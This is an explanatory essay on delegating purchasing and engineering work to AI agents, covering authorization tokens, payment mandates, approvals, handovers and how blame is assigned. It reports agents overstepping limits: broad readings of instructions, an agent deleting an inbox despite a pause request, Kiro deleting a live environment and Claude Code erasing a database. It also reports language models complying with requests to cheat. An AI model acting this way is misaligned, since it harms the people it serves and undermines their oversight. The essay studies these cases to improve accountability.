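None of Marta's limits stopped the order. The supplier was on the approved list, the order was below €6,000, the total had reached only €19,600 and the authority had five days left. The agent's reading of the instruction was also defensible. It compared each price with the last price it had paid, so neither of the first two increases was more than 5%. Marta had meant 5% above €120, which would have ruled out the order on day 12.

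### Tokens that name both the person and the agent

A program that acts for someone on another system usually presents an access token instead of the person's password. The token shows what the program may do. OAuth is a widely used standard for granting such access. If the agent used an ordinary token in Marta's name, the ordering system could record her as the buyer on day 16, when she was on holiday.

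An extension to OAuth allows a token to name the agent as well. Simplified, its contents might look like this:

```
{
  "sub":   "marta",
  "act":   { "sub": "purchasing-agent" },
  "scope": "create orders",
  "exp":   "day 16, 11:00"
}
```

The "sub" field names the person on whose behalf the program acts, and "act" names the program. However, McGuinness (2026) notes in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* that existing specifications provide the components but no consistent way to combine them. His document is a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the OAuth standard. An earlier draft, *OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath and Dissanayaka, 2025), dealt with consent. It proposed that the request name the agent seeking access and that the agent prove its identity before receiving a token. That draft expired in February 2026.

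An agent's authority can continue after its access token expires. Access tokens often last an hour or less, but the software obtains new ones for as long as the underlying grant remains valid. Short-lived tokens still make withdrawal more effective, because many systems check only a token's signature and expiry time. On those systems, a token issued before Marta cancels the grant can keep working until it expires.

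If the subordinate agent needs access to supplier catalogues, its token could name Marta, the purchasing agent and itself. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that OAuth permits such a chain but has no common rules for preserving or checking it as one token replaces another, so one system might drop part of the chain that the previous system kept. McGuinness (2026) proposes in *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* using signed receipts to record the earlier steps.

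But even a perfect chain records only how access passed from one program to another, not who influenced a decision. The subordinate agent recommended the coarse filter but didn't place the order. Its name would appear in the catalogue's log, but the token for the order would list only Marta and the purchasing agent. An investigator would need the agents' traces to connect the log entry to the order.

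### Agents with their own accounts

A company can also give an agent its own account. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, a product for managing agents' identities, requires each identity to have at least one sponsor. A sponsor is a business representative who is accountable for the identity's purpose and decides whether to keep it. Sponsors have no technical access. Owners, who are technical administrators, handle the setup and credentials.

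This separation fits many workplaces, because Marta knows why the company needs filters and an administrator knows how to disable an account. But Marta may have to find an administrator before she can stop the agent. The company should decide in advance whom she calls and whether that person is available on weekends.

Microsoft also offers access packages, which group an agent's permissions under one approval and can set an end date for them. If Marta's agent had its own account with a package that ended on day 21, the agent would lose access even if she forgot about it. The ordering system would also record the agent as the buyer, but anyone reading the record would have to look up the agent's sponsor to find a person.

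### Signed mandates for an absent buyer

A seller who receives an order from an agent may want proof that a person wanted this purchase. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025, provides such proof through mandates, digital documents with a signature that exposes any later change. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of someone who wants two concert tickets close to the main stage for no more than $1,000, and won't be there when they go on sale. The purchase would work as follows:

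1. The agent drafts "open" mandates with the buyer's conditions, such as the permitted sellers, items and budget.
2. A trusted screen shows the buyer these conditions, and she confirms them, for example with a fingerprint. Ordinary code has to run this screen, not a language model.
3. The buyer leaves. The agent later fills a cart, and the seller signs a record of its contents and price.
4. The agent signs "closed" mandates for that exact cart with its own digital key. The open mandates name this key, so another program can't use them.
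5. The seller checks the cart against the buyer's conditions, and the payment companies check the payment. Signed receipts record the result.

According to the technical specification, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, these documents can serve as evidence in a dispute of what the buyer and the other parties saw. The strength of that evidence depends on whose key signed the open mandates. AP2 also lets the company that provides the agent sign with its own key, in which case the signature shows only that the company vouched for the buyer's consent.

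A mandate could have stopped the order on day 16. AP2 lets a buyer list acceptable products by their identifiers, and a seller would have had to reject an order for a coarse filter that wasn't on Marta's list. But the agent couldn't have bought a suitable substitute either, unless Marta had listed it in advance or come back to approve it. A seller that isn't sure it can meet a buyer's conditions can also require the buyer to return and confirm them.

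AP2 is better suited to single purchases than to three weeks of them. In the current version, the agent can't use one open checkout mandate for several orders, and the designers still have to work out how a multi-order mandate could avoid duplicate orders. Marta would need a separate mandate for each order, including those due during her leave. The specification also recommends the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and a sample mandate in the documentation lasts one hour. Passing a mandate between shopping agents is outside the specification's scope, so AP2 wouldn't yet cover a subordinate agent that did the buying.

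### Who authorised the order on day 16

Suppose the paint shop rejects the filters on day 18 and the company tries to reconstruct what happened.

| Question | Record with the answer | What may be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who gave the agent its authority? | Marta's grant on day 1 | Her exact instruction, if the company stored only the permissions |
| Who placed the order? | The ordering system's log | The agent's name, if it used a token that named only Marta |
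| Who suggested the coarse filter? | The subordinate agent's trace | A link between that trace and the order |
| Why did it count as equivalent? | The message between the two agents | The required grade, which neither agent mentioned |
| Who was supervising? | The sponsor record, which names Marta | Jonas's promise to stand in, which nobody wrote down |
| Who approved this filter? | None | A decision by any person |

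The formal records could easily mislead the company. They would correctly show that Marta authorised orders from approved suppliers, but she had never seen a price above €126 or heard of the coarse filter.

AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises companies to log who reviewed each operation, when they answered and what they decided. With a standing approval, such a log would have an entry for day 1 but none for day 16. The log would be more useful if each order's record pointed to the approval that allowed it. An investigator could then see that the company had bought a new product from a new supplier based on a 15-day-old decision about a different filter.

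### How small departures add up

Marta's agent might make 200 decisions in three weeks, counting every choice of quantity, delivery date, supplier and wording. Suppose each decision independently has a 1% chance of differing from what she would have wanted. The chance that all 200 match her wishes is then 0.99^200, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one differs is about 87%.

On average, the agent would depart from her wishes twice. Most departures might be harmless, such as a delivery on Thursday instead of Wednesday. The chance of even one departure would fall to 10% if the agent departed from her wishes in only about one decision in 1,900.

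The calculation assumes that the decisions are independent, meaning that one departure doesn't change the chance of another. A lasting misunderstanding breaks this assumption. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent misreads its instruction on day 1 and gets all 200 decisions wrong, and otherwise it gets them all right. The average is still two departures per run, but the chance of any departure is only 1%. If a company ran 100 agents like this, it would expect one run to go completely wrong. With independent errors, it would expect about 87 runs to contain departures, usually only a few in each.

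Unequal risks make less difference to the chance of at least one departure. If 190 routine decisions each had a 0.1% chance of a departure and ten unusual ones each had an 18% chance, the average would still be about two departures, and the chance of at least one would be 89%. But nine in ten departures would come from the ten unusual decisions, such as how to respond to a price increase or whether to accept a new product, so a person who reviewed only those ten would see most of what went wrong.

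Departures can also compound. Because the agent compares each price with the last one, ten increases of 5% would take a carton from €120 to €195 without triggering a search for another supplier. A fixed ceiling of €126 would have caught the second increase.

An agent can also lose details over a long run. Osmani (2026) explains in *Long-running Agents* that such agents work across many context windows. A context window is the text that a model can take in at once, so an agent that works for weeks has to resume from material it saved earlier. If its notes on day 15 say "keep filters in stock", they omit the word "usual", which was the only hint that the grade mattered.

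### When an approval goes stale

An approval goes stale when the facts it was based on change but the permission remains in force. AWS explains that with a standing approval, people exercise judgement when they grant it instead of at each action. When Marta gave her approval on day 1, she had in mind a familiar filter costing about €120. By day 16, everything about the order except the quantity had changed, but her approval still applied.

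AWS recommends limiting each standing approval to a specific command, set of parameters or resource, and making it revocable. Riskier operations should either be ineligible for standing approval or need to be confirmed again at set intervals. Marta's approval was limited by supplier and amount but not by product. She could have limited it to one product code and one maximum price, and required the agent to ask about anything else.

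AWS also lists financial transactions among the operations that need stricter approval. Following that advice would have taken little effort here, because the agent makes about 200 decisions but places only four or five orders. A person could approve every order without tiring of the prompts.

A renewal date makes someone review the agent even if no rule has detected a change. With weekly renewals, Marta would have reviewed it on day 8, when the price had risen once. Jonas would have reviewed it on day 15 and might have seen the quote for €139, but not the wrong order, which went out the next day. A good renewal screen would show what had changed since the last renewal, including prices, suppliers and products. A screen with only the question "Renew for seven days?" is another approval prompt, and people approve nearly all of those.

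A checkpoint tied to an event would have worked better. If the agent had been required to stop before its first purchase of any new product, the question would have come up on day 16, before the agent spent the money. Renewal dates are more useful for changes that nobody thought to write a rule for, such as the paint shop closing for the summer.

Confidence in an agent can also become outdated when its setting changes. Goldman (2026) reports in Fortune that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried an agent called OpenClaw in a test inbox for weeks before using it on her real one. It then deleted the whole inbox, even though she had told it to pause and ask for confirmation first. Yue had to run to the computer that hosted the agent. A company that relies on an agent for weeks therefore needs a way for staff to stop it from anywhere, and should test that method before the agent starts.

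### When the instruction leaves room for interpretation

Marta's instruction left unclear which filters were "usual", what made another filter "equivalent", and which price the 5% referred to. A colleague in purchasing might have known or asked. The agent had permission to proceed, so it could choose a meaning and place the order. OpenAI has reported that some of its agents read routine instructions as giving them wider permission than people intended.

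AP2 requires an agent to restate what it thinks the buyer wants before she lets it make the purchase unattended. This would probably have helped Marta. If the agent had replied that it would compare each price with the last order, she could have corrected it in a sentence. It might not have mentioned the filter's grade, though, because on day 1 it had no reason to look for a substitute. A checkpoint when the agent first has to interpret "equivalent" would catch more, provided the software can detect that moment, which is much harder than detecting a new product code.

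Feedback can widen or narrow an agent's scope without anyone editing the instruction. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that OpenAI's dots, a family of always-on agents, learn their owner's preferences from feedback. Suppose Marta praises a similar agent on day 3 for finding cheaper gloves. The agent might then give price more weight than she does, even though the formal grant hasn't changed. At renewal, she should be able to see what the agent has learned about her as well as what it is allowed to do.

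Spending limits cap the cost of ambiguity, though they don't resolve it. After the order on day 16, the agent had €5,400 left, enough for 48 more cartons of the wrong filters, so it could have spent at most €9,856 on them in total. Without that limit, it could have kept reordering until its authority expired. A separate limit for new products, say €500, would have let it buy a few cartons for the paint shop to test.

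### When the supervisor goes on leave

Marta's permissions stayed in force while she was on leave, although she was the person who understood them. The agent's task had not changed, so nothing prompted it to stop.

The tools for handing over an agent mostly deal with people who leave for good. Microsoft's *Manage agent identities in your organization* explains that when a sponsor leaves the company, the software automatically makes her manager the new sponsor. This prevents the agent from being left without a sponsor. But in its guidance on handovers, Microsoft warns that unless the company sets up additional workflows, nobody receives an alert and the agent keeps its permissions. The manager could therefore be accountable for an agent without knowing it exists.

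Even this transfer doesn't happen when a sponsor goes on holiday. According to Microsoft, the workflow tasks that notify managers and cosponsors are available only when a sponsor changes roles or leaves the organisation. On day 16 the records would still name Marta, and any notice about expiring access might sit unread in her inbox. A company could avoid this by naming a second sponsor from the start, or by linking the agent's authority to the calendar that already records who is away.

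Besides having his name entered in the record, Jonas needs to know what Marta knew. If she had written down that the paint shop needs a fine grade and that prices were rising, he could have recognised the problem. A useful handover would also include the original instruction, any corrections she had made and how to stop the agent. Jonas should record when he accepts the handover, so that there is never a day when each of them believes the other is in charge.

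Checkpoints can make an absence worse if nobody has planned for it. Suppose the agent had to ask about the €132 price on day 12, and the request went to Marta. The order would wait, and the warehouse might run out of filters before she came back. A time limit that passed the request on to Jonas would prevent this. If he didn't answer either, AWS suggests that the default should typically be to block the action, which is safe for an order that can wait a week. If the order can't wait, the company might allow a small order of the usual filters and leave the rest until someone replies.

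A renewal date is a useful safeguard. If the authority had been due for renewal on day 10, Marta would have had to decide before she left whether to pass it to Jonas, lower its spending limits or suspend it. It makes sense to end a grant on the day its supervisor goes away, even if the work will take longer.

### Always-on agents in late 2026

By the end of 2026 several vendors offered agents that keep working while their users are away. OpenAI launched its version, called dots, on 29 September. Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, can reach more than 4,000 apps and can pursue a goal without direction at every step, according to Riley. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* describes them as assistants that can take on "ongoing responsibilities". OpenAI extended them to more customers on 2 December, and they are now available worldwide on the Plus, Pro and Business plans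 and on by default for Enterprise customers.

Meta released its Muse agent in the United States on 8 September. Amazon Quick added agents that work continuously in the background, according to HKU SPACE's copy of Amazon's announcement, *Get back hours every day with autonomous agents in Amazon Quick*. Anthropic's Claude Cowork can run scheduled tasks overnight without the user's computer, according to the newsletter AI Box. ClawBeat's *Nine agents now work while you sleep* (2026) also lists Google's Gemini Spark and Microsoft's Copilot Autopilot. Some of the agents on ClawBeat's list can spend money.

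OpenAI uses both software checks and user review to control agents called dots. When a dot looks for useful work that nobody has assigned, it has read-only access to the user's connected apps. Actions that could affect accounts or share information must pass an automated review, and a monitoring system can pause or stop the dot. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes". Its help centre, OpenAI's *ChatGPT*, also explains how to review and approve purchases.

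Teams have had a similar product since April. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes shared agents that run long workflows within permissions set by the organisation. According to The Decoder, users choose which tools and data an agent can access and when it must ask for approval, which can include before sending an email. A careful team has a good deal of control, but the protection depends on settings that someone may have chosen weeks earlier.

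The product closest to Marta's agent is a specialist dot, which OpenAI previewed at the September launch. An employer gives each specialist dot an identity and credentials of its own for one defined job. OpenAI tested such agents internally on procurement and invoice processing, and its engineers help customers define each agent's responsibilities during a pilot. The pilot would be a good time to settle what "equivalent" means and who takes over during a holiday.

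Asking users to review consequential work is sensible, but they have to recognise which work is consequential and know enough to judge it. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. The tester could easily judge the invoice, because he knew what work he had done. If Marta's agent had asked Jonas to approve the order on day 16, he would have seen a filter of the right size from an approved supplier, €27 a carton cheaper than the usual one. He could have recognised the mistake only if he knew which grade the paint shop needed.

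## How blame and responsibility are assigned inside a company

When the paint shop rejects the filters, someone at the company will ask whose fault it was. They could be asking what caused the order, whose job it was to prevent it, who deserves blame, or who has to answer for it.

The purchasing agent caused the order by acting on the subordinate agent's suggestion. Marta's vague instruction and the lack of a checkpoint for new products also contributed. But someone can help cause a loss without being at fault, as the driver who delivered the filters did.

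A duty to prevent an outcome exists before anything goes wrong and usually comes with a job. Marta had this duty as the agent's supervisor, and Jonas took on part of it when he agreed to watch the agent. People deserve blame when they have acted badly or failed to do something they should have done. People who did neither can still be held accountable. For example, the head of purchasing may have to explain the €4,480 to the finance director, even if she first heard of the filters on day 18.

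The company can restrict the agent or switch it off, but the agent has no job to lose and can't repay the money. Blaming it also wouldn't fix the instruction or add the missing checkpoint.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually hold that a person deserves blame for an outcome only if she had enough control to prevent it and knew, or was in a position to know, that it was likely. Someone who didn't know may still deserve blame for not checking if she had reason to check and could easily have done so.

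Suppose the agent had asked Jonas to approve the order on day 16, and he had said yes.

| Person | Control | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Jonas, who approved the order | Could refuse it | Saw the price, size and supplier, but had never heard of the grade |
| Marta, who delegated the task | Chose the instruction and the limits, but was away on day 16 | Knew which filters the paint shop used, but not that the agent was about to buy others |
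| The system's owner in IT | Could require a stop before any new product | Could foresee bad substitutions in general, but not this one |
| The vendor | Shaped how the agent handles vague instructions | Knew the agent's common failures, but nothing about the paint shop |

Nobody had both control over this order and the knowledge to judge it, but people can still deserve blame for earlier choices. Marta could have taken a minute to tell Jonas about the grade before she left, and the system's owner could have added the checkpoint. These failings are modest, but they are worse than anything Jonas did, even though his name would be on the approval.

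The vendor would deserve more blame if it knew that its agent guessed the meaning of words like "equivalent" but told customers that the agent would ask. A company can't discipline a vendor, though. It can complain, make a claim under the contract or switch to another product.

The conditions are easiest to apply when one person fills several roles. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code. A setup mistake on his new laptop left the software unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. It erased the live site, including a database with years of course material, which he later restored with help from AWS. Grigorev wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" and had removed safety checks by letting it make and carry out the changes from start to finish.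 In a company, different people often delegate the task, own the system and decide whether to keep approval prompts, but Grigorev did all three, so it was reasonable for him to take most of the blame.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

With an ordinary machine, these conditions usually identify who is to blame. A driver who ignores a red light is to blame for the resulting crash. If his brakes fail without warning, he isn't, but the garage or the manufacturer may be.

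In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) argued that learning machines break this pattern because neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what such a machine will do, so neither can fairly be held responsible. Unless society stopped using these machines, which he thought unrealistic, he argued that it would face a gap that traditional ways of assigning responsibility cannot bridge.

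The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* presents the argument that the less people can directly control a technology or intervene in it, the less reasonable it is to hold them responsible. By that argument, an agent that orders filters on its own for three weeks creates a larger responsibility gap than one that stops for approval before every payment.

A strong reply is that those who choose to deploy a system remain fully responsible for what it does. Nobody could have predicted the order on day 16, but anyone who gives an agent €25,000 and three weeks can predict that some of its orders may be wrong. The company chose the limits and the checks, and it could have chosen not to use an agent at all. Philosophers make the same point about military robots. A commander who deploys one may not know whom it will kill, but he knows that it could kill the wrong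 people.

This reply is convincing about accountability but less so about blame. The company took the risk for its own benefit, so it should explain what happened and bear the loss. But suppose it had tested the agent, capped the agent's spending and reviewed a sample of its orders, and still lost money through an error that nobody could reasonably have guarded against. The company would have to answer for the loss, though it's hard to say who acted badly.

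*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. Companies already accept some losses for which nobody deserves blame, such as storm damage. AI agents differ from storms because managers choose to use them. If unpredictability excused people, managers would have a reason to prefer agents that nobody understands. Under the argument from deployment, unpredictability is no excuse, because someone can be held responsible for choosing an unpredictable tool.

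It doesn't settle who that someone is. A director who has never seen a trace may have decided to deploy the agent, while the clerk who reads the traces had no say. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap meant tackling companies like Google and Apple. That would address the balance of power between companies and the public, but it wouldn't help Marta and Jonas work out their own shares of the responsibility.

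### The moral crumple zone

People often blame someone even when nobody is fairly to blame, the situation Matthias worried about. Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) uses that term for cases in which people wrongly hold a person responsible who had limited control over an automated system. She based the idea on well-known accidents and the media coverage that followed. An Observer column about her work, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, applies the idea to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the pilots of an Air France plane and the safety driver in an Uber self-driving car.

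The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the driver, but in Elish's analogy the human takes the impact and the technology stays intact. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography in business, notes that this can happen accidentally or intentionally. A company may sincerely believe that its approver was in charge. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* describes the reassuring idea behind this belief, which is that human judgement can always override the machine if there is a "human in the loop".

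The clerk who approved the payment for 40 cartons used a screen that left out the delivery note. She is still an obvious person to blame, because she had a button that could stop the payment and so seems, from outside, to have been in control. If the company reprimands her but doesn't change the screen, the next clerk will face the same prompt.

The crumple zone concept can also excuse too much. Some operators do have the time, information and authority to prevent an accident, and calling them a crumple zone would hide a real failure. Whether the blame is misplaced depends on how much control the operator had, which the concept doesn't measure. One test is how other competent people would have done in the same position. Most of Anthropic's professional testers approved a plainly dangerous command, so approval at the prompt was a poor basis for blaming any one of them.

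### Amazon's outages, December 2025 to March 2026

The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that an AWS system had gone down for 13 hours in mid-December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the incident said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior AWS employee called this and another outage "small but entirely foreseeable", because engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention.

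Amazon responded that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". A set of permissions gave more access than it should have, and Amazon said the same could happen with any developer tool or with manual work. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track cloud spending, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said no customers had contacted it about the problem. It still added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to the live system.

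These accounts are more compatible than they sound. The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro normally needs two people to sign off before it can push changes, but that in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than expected. Those permissions would explain why the agent was able to delete the environment, but deleting it would still have been the agent's choice. According to Gizmodo, Amazon called the AI's involvement a "coincidence". That description is unfair if few engineers with the same permissions would have chosen to delete a live environment, because the agent would then have made a difference.

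Both sides had reasons to prefer their version. Amazon both sells Kiro and uses it. The employees were anonymous, and Gizmodo reports that Amazon had urged its engineers to use Kiro when many would have preferred tools like Claude.

The dispute resumed in March, when Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. In the worst, on 5 March, customers couldn't check out or see prices for about six hours. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible for the site's infrastructure, devoted part of a weekly meeting to the problems. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, a Financial Times article, reported that he told staff junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off AI-assisted changes.

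Roytburg (2026) reports in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* that an internal document for the meeting had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. Treadwell also wrote that best practices and safeguards for generative AI weren't yet fully established, and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most important parts of the site. The HR Digest quotes him calling these measures temporary and promising more durable safeguards, some of them run by agents.

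Amazon rejected much of this. It said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon also said it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI, and told Fortune that the senior sign-off rule didn't exist.

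NDTV, citing Business Insider, later reported a 90-day "code safety reset" for 335 critical systems at Amazon, which required engineers to get two reviews and document each change. If that is accurate, Amazon could have made review stricter for everyone while truthfully denying that it had a special rule for AI-assisted work. It is unclear from the published accounts whether this explains the contradiction.

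| Question | Financial Times and other press reports | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the December outage? | Kiro chose to delete and recreate the environment | A misconfigured role, which was user error |
| Was there a second AWS outage involving AI? | Employees described a second disruption, not in a customer-facing AWS service | No, the event happened elsewhere in Amazon |
| How much was AI involved in the retail incidents? | It was a factor in a pattern of incidents | One incident involved an AI tool, and none involved AI-written code |
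| Must senior engineers sign off AI-assisted changes? | Yes, according to Treadwell's note | No |

Amazon said in its March statement that "our systems allowed an engineering team user error to have broader impact". This is a more useful diagnosis than "user error" alone because it covers two failures, the engineer's mistake and a system that didn't contain it. Amazon could fix the system without deciding how much blame the engineer deserved.

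### Does sign-off add detection or only a name?

The senior sign-off rule, if it existed, would probably not have prevented Amazon's December outage. Kiro already needed two approvals but apparently didn't have to wait for them, so it could have bypassed a third just as easily. Peer review of access to the live system addresses the fault more directly, because a colleague might notice that a role grants too much access.

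The outage on 5 March may have been similar. The Mainstream's *Amazon launches 90-day safety reset after major outages hit Tier-1 systems* reports that, according to internal documents, engineers had deployed a change without formal approval. It also reports that some teams had skipped or relaxed two-person review. Requiring another approval helps in such cases only if software blocks changes that lack it.

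Sign-off is more likely to catch advice from an outdated wiki. A senior engineer may remember that the procedure changed last year, information that the junior engineer and the AI tool lack. But she needs to see that the proposed change is based on the wiki and have enough time to think about it.

Suppose she signs off for eight colleagues who each finish five changes a day. At 15 minutes per change, she needs ten hours. If she can spare only two, she has three minutes for each change. She will catch some obvious mistakes, but for most changes the sign-off mainly adds her name. Roytburg reports that Amazon had also cut about 30,000 corporate jobs since October. A company that adds approvals while it cuts staff should check that enough people remain to review code, though the cuts alone don't show that Amazon had too few. One Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were relying on AI so much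 that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

An engineer may prepare a change more carefully if a respected senior colleague has to sign off on it, and investigators will know whom to ask about it later. But like any second check, sign-off can also make the engineer less careful. A company can test the senior reviewer with planted errors, as it would any other reviewer. If she misses nearly all of them, her sign-off records who approved each change but adds little protection.

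In June, Hembree (2026) reported in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon's top security engineer thought human approval stopped working as a safeguard when people had to do it repeatedly, because people are inconsistent.

### How observers judge people who accept or reject AI advice

Most experiments on this question come from medicine, where a doctor who ignores a correct warning may face a jury. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes one with more than 1,300 members of the public. They read two hypothetical lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed something on a scan, in one case bleeding in a patient's brain, and decided whether he was liable. The researchers randomly varied what they told participants about AI.

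| What participants read | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | Over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleeding | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and participants learned how often the AI's all-clear is wrong | About 33% |
| AI detected the bleeding, but the radiologist didn't | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time, and the only difference was whether the AI had detected it. Judging him more harshly after a correct warning makes some sense, because he had more reason to look again. But the size of the effect depends on how often the AI raises false alarms. If nine in ten of its warnings are wrong, dismissing one is often reasonable. Michael Bernstein, who led the study, suspects that people tend to assume AI is always right. He found that telling them about its errors made them more sympathetic to the radiologist.

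The same group then tested whether the radiologist's procedure mattered. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 people read about a radiologist who wrongly rejected the AI's warning. Nearly 75% found that he had failed in his duty of care when he looked at the scan once, after the warning, compared with 53% when he looked both before and after it.

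The result suggests that people give credit for a visible effort to judge independently. But the second radiologist looked twice and also formed a view before seeing the AI's, so the study can't show which mattered. It also doesn't show that a second look catches more bleeding, since the radiologist missed it in both stories. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether looking twice would reduce liability when the AI also misses the problem.

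Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, worries that such judgements discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI, because a mistaken disagreement will count against them. Patients then undergo unnecessary follow-up tests. Office workers could develop the same habit of deferring to AI. If a clerk releases a payment that an automated reviewer has flagged and the payment turns out to be wrong, the recorded flag will make her look at fault. If she holds up a sound payment, the supplier waits, but nobody reprimands her. She may eventually stop using her own knowledge to decide which flagged payments are sound.

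Agreeing with AI can also protect people. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated and extended an experiment from *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). Participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a dose of chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

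| AI recommended | Doctor gave | 1,202 US laypeople | 1,358 German laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose | Standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard dose | Standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard dose | Nonstandard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 |
| Standard dose | Nonstandard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 |

The patient suffered harm in every version. Among Americans, the AI's support raised the ratings of the standard and nonstandard doses by 0.42 points each. The German public gave less weight to the AI when the dose was nonstandard. The researchers also asked 248 German doctors, because German courts rely heavily on medical experts. The doctors were more lenient overall, but they too gave their lowest rating, 5.31, to a doctor who rejected standard advice.

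These differences are modest. Every average is above the midpoint of 4, so participants found even the lowest-rated decision fairly defensible. Nearly half of the Americans recruited did not finish the survey or failed attention checks, and each participant judged a single written scenario. The studies also concern AI that advises a professional. A clerk whose agent has already prepared the payment may get less credit for accepting its work, particularly if checking it was her whole job.

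Hindsight also makes a missed error harder to excuse. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that once jurors have been shown an abnormality, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist could excusably have missed it. The line "0 results" in an agent's trace would look just as obvious to a manager who already knew that no delivery note existed.

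### Dishonesty under delegation

Delegation can also change what people ask for. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported, so they could earn more by lying. The researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or delegate the reporting to a machine in one of three ways.

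About 95% of people were honest when they reported the die rolls themselves. About 75% asked for honest reports when they had to give the machine an explicit rule for each number, and about 50% did when they trained it by choosing a set of examples. Only about 15% chose full accuracy when they set the machine's goal on a dial from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and the rates were similar among those who did.

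Köbis and colleagues think the vaguer methods let people profit from cheating without telling the machine to cheat. The dial may overstate the cheating, because six of its seven settings counted as dishonest and an undecided person might pick a middle one. But the main results also held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

When 390 other people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they reported asking for some cheating in about a quarter of them, with no clear difference between instructions for machines and for people. Across this task and a similar one about declaring income for tax, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for complete dishonesty, even though they earned more by complying, while language models carried out roughly 60% to 95%. An explicit ban at the end of the instructions reduced the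 models' compliance more than general reminders about honesty did.

The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and the die task involved a few cents, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. The effect of delegation also depends on the task. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation with delegation in a game where everyone loses unless the group contributes enough. The temptation to delegate selfish choices also exists with human agents. The same paper mentions an earlier experiment in which people chose human agents who would give away the least on their behalf.

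Still, the results matter for how a company assigns blame. If a manager tells an employee to cut supplier costs by 10%, whatever it takes, the employee may tell her that this would mean cheating a supplier. An agent might make the cut without raising the problem. The company should keep the exact wording of every goal, and whoever set the goal should answer for methods she could have foreseen and didn't rule out. Otherwise the clerk who approved the last step may take the blame for a result her manager wanted.

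### Assigning responsibility before something goes wrong

Every agent needs a named owner who can change its permissions, reduce its workload and stop it. The owner should answer for the design of the whole arrangement, including whether its checks catch errors. The owner shouldn't automatically be the most technical person or the one who reads the traces. They need enough authority to decide how much speed to give up for more review.

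A company that judges engineers by how much AI they use shares responsibility when they use it carelessly. In November, Amazon revised its engineering guidelines to emphasise results for customers over how much AI engineers use (Bishop, 2026, *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook*).

A reviewer should answer only for what she had the time and information to judge, so the company should define her task narrowly. "Review the payment" could cover anything from checking the arithmetic to detecting fraud by the supplier. If her task is to compare the number of cartons on two documents, the company can check whether she did it. She also needs to be able to refuse approval without proving that the agent was wrong.

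The company should also limit the clerk's workload. If 60 payments arrive in a day and she has time to check only 40 properly, the owner should decide whether the other 20 wait or go out unreviewed, and the record should show that he made the decision. If she has to approve all 60, her name will be on 20 payments she couldn't have checked properly, and the owner will never have to deal with the shortage of review time.

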